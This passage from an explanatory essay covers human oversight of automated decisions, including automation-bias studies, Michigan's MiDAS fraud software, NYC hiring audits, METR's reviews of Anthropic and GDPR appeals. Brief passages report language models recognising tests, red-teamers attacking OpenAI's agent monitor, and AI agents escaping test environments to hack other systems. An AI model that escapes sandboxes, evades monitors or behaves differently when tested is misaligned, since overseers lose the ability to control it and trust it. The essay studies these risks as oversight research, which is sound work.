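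The analysis covers collaboration in general, and many of the people in it were not acting as safety checks. Still, it is evidence that adding a person doesn't automatically make decisions more accurate. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which suggests giving reviewers work the software can't do. For example, a Larkfield reviewer who phones the plumber may learn more than one who looks at the same photographs again.

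In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people checking a language model that they knew was right most of the time. In one experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In another experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

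Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They found that the people had probably done well because they knew some answers the model couldn't give. That advantage shrinks as models become able to answer more questions, and the leading models of late 2026 can answer far more than GPT-4 could.

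People now often oversee agents that hand over finished work, which is harder to judge than a score. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

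Time spent and programming skill predicted success better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Michigan's fraud software

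Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare comparison between software working alone and software working with staff. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used MiDAS to identify suspected benefit fraud and assess penalties. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the agency demanded roughly five times what people had received in benefits.

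The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |

Overall, the state reversed about 70% of these findings. News stories often cite a 93% error rate, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

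The lower reversal rate suggests that investigators helped, but it doesn't show that they removed half the errors, because the computer may have sent them different kinds of cases. The figures also include only penalized people, so they don't show how many others the investigators cleared. People could still owe money after a finding was reversed, because in most of the reversed cases they had been overpaid without intending to commit fraud.

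The investigators still got many cases wrong, partly because the agency gave them misleading evidence. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. For example, a woman might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose her job and claim benefits for the next eight. The agency would spread her $6,500 over the 13-week quarter, so she would appear to have hidden wages of $500 a week while claiming benefits.

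The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to this averaging. The agency had reviewed about half of those cases by then. An investigator could have checked the arithmetic perfectly and still accused an innocent person. Weekly wage records would have helped more than a second investigator using the same averages.

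### Oversight as an excuse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they worsen the problem they are meant to address. They assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence mostly contradicts. Promising a human check also makes it easier for an agency to adopt software it could not otherwise defend. If the software does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to stop it.

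According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, IBM relied on doctors to catch unsafe cancer treatment recommendations from Watson for Oncology, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge them. The expectation that doctors would check the recommendations had made it easier to put a flawed product into hospitals.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the Uber crash, investigators faulted both the company's safety arrangements and the driver's distraction. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

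Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. This standard is demanding but reasonable for software that can take away someone's income. His argument is weaker as a reason to remove human overseers from systems already in use, because Michigan's findings were bad with investigators and became considerably worse without them.

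### Designing oversight that works

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism but thinks that well-designed oversight can still help. It lists 12 false assumptions about human oversight, including that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that people and machines work better together, and that operators know what to do when something goes wrong. It also rejects the assumption that oversight can make up for a defective system.

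The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from 2026, turns this into practical steps:

- Reviewers can halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without fear of punishment.
- Each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift.
- At least two people independently check decisions with serious consequences.
- The organization records every override and analyzes the reasons.
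- It regularly plants errors to see whether reviewers notice them.

The checklist also says software that needs frequent human correction shouldn't be used until its makers fix it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives similar advice in *Human review* and adds that reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior managers.

Planting errors is especially useful for measuring the catch rate in the earlier formula. If Larkfield hides 50 known errors among its claims and a reviewer finds 30, her catch rate is about 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. A second expert can recheck a sample of her overrides to estimate how often she overturns correct decisions. Airports already plant errors in a similar way, inserting fake weapons into X-ray images and telling screeners right away whether they missed one.

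Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that such reminders need to be frequent. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though both figures are based on very few cases. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

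Good oversight costs money, but often less than the automation saves. If Larkfield refuses 10,000 claims a year, reviewing each refusal for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time employees. A company that has dismissed 600 claims staff can afford three reviewers. It may prefer not to hire them, because each refusal they overturn costs it money.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

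The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many that companies and governments use for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
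- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The law is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 covers information and authority well. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case or bars employers from rewarding staff who agree with the software. A company could therefore provide an override button and set a quota that leaves reviewers no time to use it, though a regulator might argue that such oversight isn't effective.

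The Act's high-risk list includes software that prices life and health insurance but not software that settles home insurance claims, so Larkfield's system would probably fall outside Article 14.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses on the high-risk list, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, they apply from August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates cover the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

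The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Companies that follow official standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Until the new duties apply, people in the EU must rely mainly on older laws, such as the GDPR's limits on decisions made solely by software.

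### When agents work faster than people can read

Even a well-designed review process has limited capacity. If a programmer spends 10.8 minutes on each task, the average time when participants fixed a hidden defect, she can check about 33 tasks in six hours of reading. An agent that finishes a task every five minutes, day and night, produces 288 a day. Checking them all would take almost nine such reviewers, and checking the output of ten agents would take 86.

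Few companies will hire 86 people to check ten agents. Most will probably review fewer tasks or spend less time on each, and reviewers who spend less time are more likely to miss subtle errors. Requiring approval for every step would make the agents wait for people, which would remove much of the reason for using agents.

Reviewing only an AI agent's finished work takes less time than supervising it throughout, but misses some errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch mistakes and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. An AI insurance agent might misread a policy at the third of 40 steps. Every later step could follow logically from that mistake, so the final report would look consistent.

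Companies can require human approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. For example, an AI agent could request invoices and draft letters by itself, but need permission to refuse a large claim or delete a record. This works only if the people setting the rules foresee which actions could do serious harm. If they set a payment limit, for instance, a hundred small payments might each fall below it and still add up to a large loss.

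Research on overseeing agents is still limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on human oversight either uses narrow, artificial laboratory tasks or is mainly conceptual. It is therefore unclear how well experienced teams oversee their own agents over months of work, when they know the material better but may also get bored.

### Using AI to check AI

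A second AI system can check every decision and send suspicious cases to people. Suppose it flags 80% of the 500 errors in the original 10,000 decisions, along with 5% of the correct decisions. People then read 875 cases instead of 10,000. With more time for each case, they might catch 90% of the flagged errors and wrongly overturn only 2% of the flagged correct decisions. About 150 decisions would then be wrong, compared with 390 when the careful reviewer read everything alone.

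The benefit depends heavily on whether the checker makes different mistakes from the system it checks. The research on hiring models showed that language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. If the checker flagged only 40% of the errors, about 330 would remain, including 300 that never reached a person.

Vaccaro and colleagues faced this problem in their own analysis. They had a second AI agent, from a different model family, check samples of the first system's work. The two agreed closely, but the researchers warn that agreement doesn't prove accuracy. They also checked 30 papers themselves at each of three stages, as what they call a sanity check.

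AI checking is harder to evaluate when the work is too difficult for people to judge. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger model. In one method, called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This helps only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers assigned a single model an answer to argue for. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate.

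When people can still judge the work themselves, as with insurance claims, they can test the checker by reading a random sample of the cases it passed. In the example with 300 missed errors, a sample of 500 would contain about 16 errors. Even if a trained reviewer found only half of those, the company would know that the checker was missing far more than the flagged cases suggested.

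## Who can audit the systems and the companies

Reviewers inside a company check its software's decisions one at a time, and the company decides what to do about the mistakes they find. An audit covers the whole system or company. If outsiders do the audit well, customers and regulators don't have to rely on the company's own account.

### The parts of an audit

A useful audit needs a standard, access, independence, publication and consequences. Suppose customers suspect that Larkfield's claims software refuses too many valid claims, and Larkfield hires an examiner.

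Without a standard, the auditor can call the software "broadly fair" and nobody can prove him wrong. A usable standard might be that no more than 2% of refusals contradict the customer's policy. Without proper access, he sees only the 2,000 claims that Larkfield's managers picked, and they can leave out the claims for kitchens with old water stains. If Larkfield provides half his income, he may count doubtful refusals as correct because he wants to be rehired next year.

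Even an honest examiner with full access may change nothing. If he finds that 5% of refusals were wrong and Larkfield keeps his report secret, the managers can ignore it. If Larkfield publishes the report but no regulator, court or customer acts on it, the software can still be making the same errors a year later.

### What auditors can see

The amount of access determines which faults an auditor can find. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare several levels. The three main ones would work like this at Larkfield:

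| Access | What an auditor can do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the system ("black-box") | Submit invented claims and read the decisions | Similar claims that get different answers | Rare faults, and behavior that changes during a test |
| Inspecting its internals ("white-box") | Trace how the model processes a claim, or retrain a copy | Hidden abilities, and inputs that cause failures | What the managers wanted the software to do |
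| Seeing documents and staff | Read training records, test results and messages, and interview engineers | Design choices, known faults and ignored warnings | Faults that nobody at the company has noticed |

Querying a system takes few resources and can be very informative. An auditor could submit the same claim for a flooded kitchen twice, changing only the customer's neighborhood, and see whether the decision changes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least query access, because it produces concrete evidence about the actual system.

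But random queries rarely find rare faults. If a fault affects a fraction p of claims and an auditor submits n random ones, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

Chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a fault that affects one claim in 10,000, an auditor who submits 2,000 claims has only an 18% chance of seeing it.

A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Language models sometimes recognize tests too, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes.

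Auditors who can inspect a model's internals can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model toward a failure, and try those first instead of guessing. They can also retrain a copy to test whether it still holds dangerous knowledge. A developer may have trained a model to refuse questions about making weapons without removing the knowledge, and a little further training can bring the answers back. Casper and colleagues consider this test important because someone who stole the model could retrain it in the same way. Even full access has limits, because researchers can interpret only parts of what happens inside a large model.

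Some questions concern the company more than the model. If a manager sent engineers a message telling them to make Larkfield's software refuse 1% more, that message would be better evidence of the motive than anything in the model. Outsiders may also need to examine systems that customers never use. In October 2026, METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses that nobody could have found through an ordinary ChatGPT account.

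AI developers have serious reasons to limit access. A stolen model could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor and dangerous in the hands of criminals, and each extra person with access increases the risk of a leak. An evaluator who works with several developers might also carry one company's methods to another, even by accident. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

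To reduce these risks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests on the developer's computers without receiving a copy of the model, work in secure rooms, and sign contracts that make them liable for leaks. These precautions work fairly well against theft, but they don't help the public judge whether to believe an auditor who can't publish the evidence.

### New York City's hiring audits

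New York City was the first place to require bias audits of hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain tools unless an independent auditor has checked them within the past year and the employer has published a summary. According to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), employers have had to comply since July 2023 and must tell candidates about the software at least ten business days in advance.

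The main measurement is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If software recommends 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software. Rejected applicants might still cite that ratio in a lawsuit under other laws.

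The ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would have missed the problem Kyle Behm suspected, that a shared hiring algorithm was marking him down for a mental health condition.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. Only 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice for applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

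These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment. The city's rules narrowed this to cases where an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence.

Suppose two companies buy the same software, and recruiters at both interview only applicants who score above 70. One company admits that the score outweighs everything else and pays for an audit. The other says its recruiters give equal weight to the score and the résumé, so it publishes nothing. An applicant can't tell whether the second company is exempt, breaking the law, or not using such software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

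Employers' discretion may also skew which audits get published. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have treated groups that evenly, but an employer with a bad result could also stop using the software or decide that the law didn't cover it, and the public would never see the audit.

Fines go up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts separately, so a year of violations could cost more than $500,000. The fines are large enough to matter if the city imposes them, but its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to detect violations, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

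In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of this enforcement. His staff rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed and found 17 cases of possible noncompliance, where the department had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). They judged enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints badly (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

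Better enforcement would catch employers who plainly break the law, but it wouldn't close the loophole in the law's scope. A simpler rule would cover all employers that use software to score or rank applicants, regardless of how much weight they say they give the results. More employers would then pay for audits they may not need, but any employer that used such software without an audit would clearly be breaking the rule.

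### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviews of advanced AI developers have mostly depended on the developers' permission. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and has let METR review several of these reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

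In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company didn't intend. The three METR researchers saw only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, but did neither.

They thought the risk was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

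METR had far more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

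METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup.

Anthropic's redactions to this assessment removed most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research down. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the central estimate. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

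Access to private documents still made a difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

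In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

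METR's review may have influenced that statement, but METR could not have forced Anthropic to make it or to slow down afterwards. Anthropic chose METR as the evaluator, decided what METR could see and publish, and wrote the policy that contains the threshold. Anthropic can also change that policy, and its August report includes an updated threshold for automated research.

Elected politicians have not obtained the evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic in November for the full assessment. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied on December 4 that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but not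 a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by December 11.

Byrne rightly distinguishes between publishing Anthropic's research methods and letting a few legislators read them in a locked room. Competitors could use published methods, but the legislators' access would pose a much smaller risk. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, though it already accepts that risk with METR.

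The terms of access have recently improved. In October, Anthropic said it had started giving METR's team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

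### Who can compel a developer

When access is voluntary, a developer can refuse it. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute that tests AI for safety, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, request access to source code, and test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to fix it, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

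The Commission may soon use these powers. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could inspect the models a company sells but might have no power over a stronger model the company is still developing.

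The United States has a voluntary agreement instead, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". On December 3, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish.

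The companies also promised to form internal safety teams and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are due. Nobody has fully defined the "key areas" the controls must cover, according to ifeng's *White House Super Intelligence task force meets six companies* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Semafor. The first auditors may therefore start work before they have a standard to audit against.

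Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger laws in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Anthropic has begun some of this voluntarily, but Congress has not made it law.

| | European Commission | White House Accord | Amodei's proposal |
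|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2 | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31 | Not law |
| Access | Documents, models and source code | No public minimum | Evaluators inside companies |
| What could follow a bad finding | Fines, or limits on selling the model | No legal penalty | Government could block training |

The Commission has the strongest legal powers, but METR's staff have probably seen more of how one developer works. A regulator that can demand any document still needs to know which documents exist. Evaluators who talk to researchers every day may notice a problem that nobody has written down, and a law could let them report such problems directly to a regulator.

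Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worries that companies may give evaluators' findings little weight when making decisions. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. For example, a company might claim that its monitoring catches 95% of attempts by its AI agents to leave a test environment. Evaluators could stage 200 attempts and count how many the monitoring misses. That count would be much harder to dispute than a general opinion about safety.

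### Auditing governments

A government agency that audits its own software has the same conflict of interest as a company that audits its own. Many countries already have independent public auditors who could audit these systems instead. These auditors usually report to a legislature or, like New York's Comptroller, are elected, so the head of an agency they audit can't dismiss them.

New York's Comptroller has examined governments' use of AI as well as employers'. In 2025, his staff audited four state agencies that used AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners and detecting driver's license fraud. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that they found no inventory of these systems, little training and inadequate safeguards. A 2026 audit of New York City found that the city relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit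 finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. An agency can leave software unreported if it doesn't consider it AI, much as an employer can decide that the hiring law doesn't apply.

Public auditors can uncover more when they choose which systems to examine. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government used and found that six failed basic requirements, such as controls against bias or unauthorized access. Such offices usually can't order an agency to stop using a system, so they depend on ministers, legislators or voters to act on what they publish.

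Secret systems are harder to audit. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If the US Department of War used AI to search Americans' messages, an ordinary auditor might never learn that the system existed. Courts and legislative committees can inspect secret programs, but they need staff who understand the software, and they can rarely tell the public what they find.

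### Paid endorsements and the lessons of financial auditing

Critics worry that companies will buy audits as a form of advertising. Pymetrics, whose software used games to recommend job applicants to employers, paid for a 2021 audit by university researchers. Several Pymetrics employees, including a co-founder, co-authored the resulting paper. The researchers had access to source code and found that the software met its target of an impact ratio of at least 0.8. They did not test whether applicants who did well at the games were better at the jobs, so people could take even an honest audit as reassurance about something the researchers had not examined.

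Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for evaluators' access or reporting. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report could hurt that business. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

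METR avoids the payment problem but still depends on companies for access. It has acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. It also disclosed that one member of its November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

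Financial auditors had these problems long before AI evaluators did. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to the same client. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed the rules for companies listed in the United States:

- Independent directors hire and oversee the auditor, instead of the executives whose work it checks.
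- An auditor can't sell many kinds of consulting to a company it audits.
- The partner in charge of an audit has to hand it over after five years.
- A public board inspects audit firms and can punish them for poor work.

Most of these rules would suit AI developers. The signers of the White House Accord aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. That committee could hire the auditor, but the companies have promised to hire one a month earlier. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also borrows from financial auditing and proposes that auditors judge a company against explicit criteria. Evaluators still disagree about how to measure a model's safety, whereas accountants had decades to agree on their criteria.

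The best evidence that changing who pays auditors can make them more honest comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published the results of a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories began to pollute less.

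A similar fund for AI audits could collect fees from every large developer and let a public body assign the evaluators. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could test the same chimney. To check METR's estimate, a second evaluator would need to see the data that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic could allow this without publishing the data.

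## Contesting a decision

An audit might show that Larkfield wrongly refuses 5% of claims, but the retired teacher needs someone to change one refusal. To contest it, she needs:

- notice that software refused her claim and that she can appeal
- the reasons for the refusal
- access to the evidence against her, and a chance to add her own
- enough time to prepare, and a ruling before it is too late to help
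- a reviewer with the power to order payment
- protection while she waits, such as money for emergency repairs

One missing item can make the others worthless. Kyle Behm, the job applicant who kept failing the same hiring algorithm, could not challenge it until he learned it existed. Patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health insurance program for older people, get notice and a right to appeal, but a nursing home patient may get only two days' warning that coverage will end. If she stays during her appeal and loses, she has to pay for the extra days.

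### Explanations, reasons and appeals

An explanation of a system describes how it treats everyone. Larkfield could tell all its customers that its software compares their photographs with those from old claims and looks for signs of slow leaks. The reasons for a decision concern one case. For example, the software might have classified the teacher's damage as a slow leak because a photograph shows a brown stain under the sink. She can rebut that reason, because the stain comes from a leak she had repaired years earlier. An appeal lets her present her rebuttal to someone who can order the payment. A company can offer an explanation, reasons or an appeal without offering the other two.

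Douglas (2025) points out in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that accurate reasons can be hard to get from modern AI. A lender using a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of simple questions, can see which answer led to a refusal. With a large language model, engineers have to estimate the reasons afterwards, for example by changing the input slightly and watching how the output changes. These estimates can be wrong, so the teacher might explain away the stain when something else in her photographs caused the refusal. Douglas would therefore allow full automation only with models that people can interpret.

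This limit would rule out much of the most accurate software. A fresh review is a good alternative when someone can check the facts, because an appeals officer can compare the teacher's photographs with her policy without knowing why the software refused her. It works less well for predictions. No one can check now whether a borrower will repay a loan next year, so a rejected borrower depends much more on accurate reasons.

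### Contestation as due process

Due process is the principle that a government must follow a fair procedure before it takes something important from a person. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency stopped someone's welfare payments, because the person might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. Courts now weigh what the person could lose, how much an extra procedure would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost the government.

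The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was undermining these protections. Software could end people's benefits without explanation, and hearing officers tended to trust it. Programmers accidentally changed the law when translating it into code. In Colorado, they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron wanted such systems to record which rules they applied in each case and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output.

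The US Constitution's due process rules restrain governments, not private insurers. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to contest important automated decisions by companies too. US law already provides such a right for credit card bills. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must investigate within 90 days. During the investigation, it can't collect the disputed amount or report the cardholder as late.

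Kaminski and Urban distinguish laws that set out detailed steps for contesting a decision from laws that only state a general right to contest it. A general right can cover many kinds of decisions, but it lets each company design its own appeals process, and a company that saves money by refusing claims has little reason to design a good one.

### Rights under EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest a decision made solely by software, obtain human intervention and state their point of view when the decision's legal basis is a contract or their consent. If a law authorizes the decision instead, that law must contain its own safeguards. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

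Article 22 doesn't require the reviewer to be independent, and it doesn't suspend the decision during a challenge. Larkfield could assign the review to one of its own employees and keep the teacher's $18,000 until the review was finished.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes a ruling on how much companies have to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too weak. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by neither giving the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor adequately explaining why it couldn't. When the customer tried to enforce this judgment, another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

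The EU Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since most people couldn't follow it. The Court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might say it would have approved a loan if the applicant had missed one payment instead of three.

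Dun & Bradstreet could not withhold the information just by calling it a trade secret. A company that makes this claim must give the material to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

This procedure stops companies from judging their own claims to secrecy, but it adds another step to the dispute. Few people would go through two Austrian courts and the EU's highest court over a €10 phone contract. Those who do can still help others, because the ruling binds companies across the EU.

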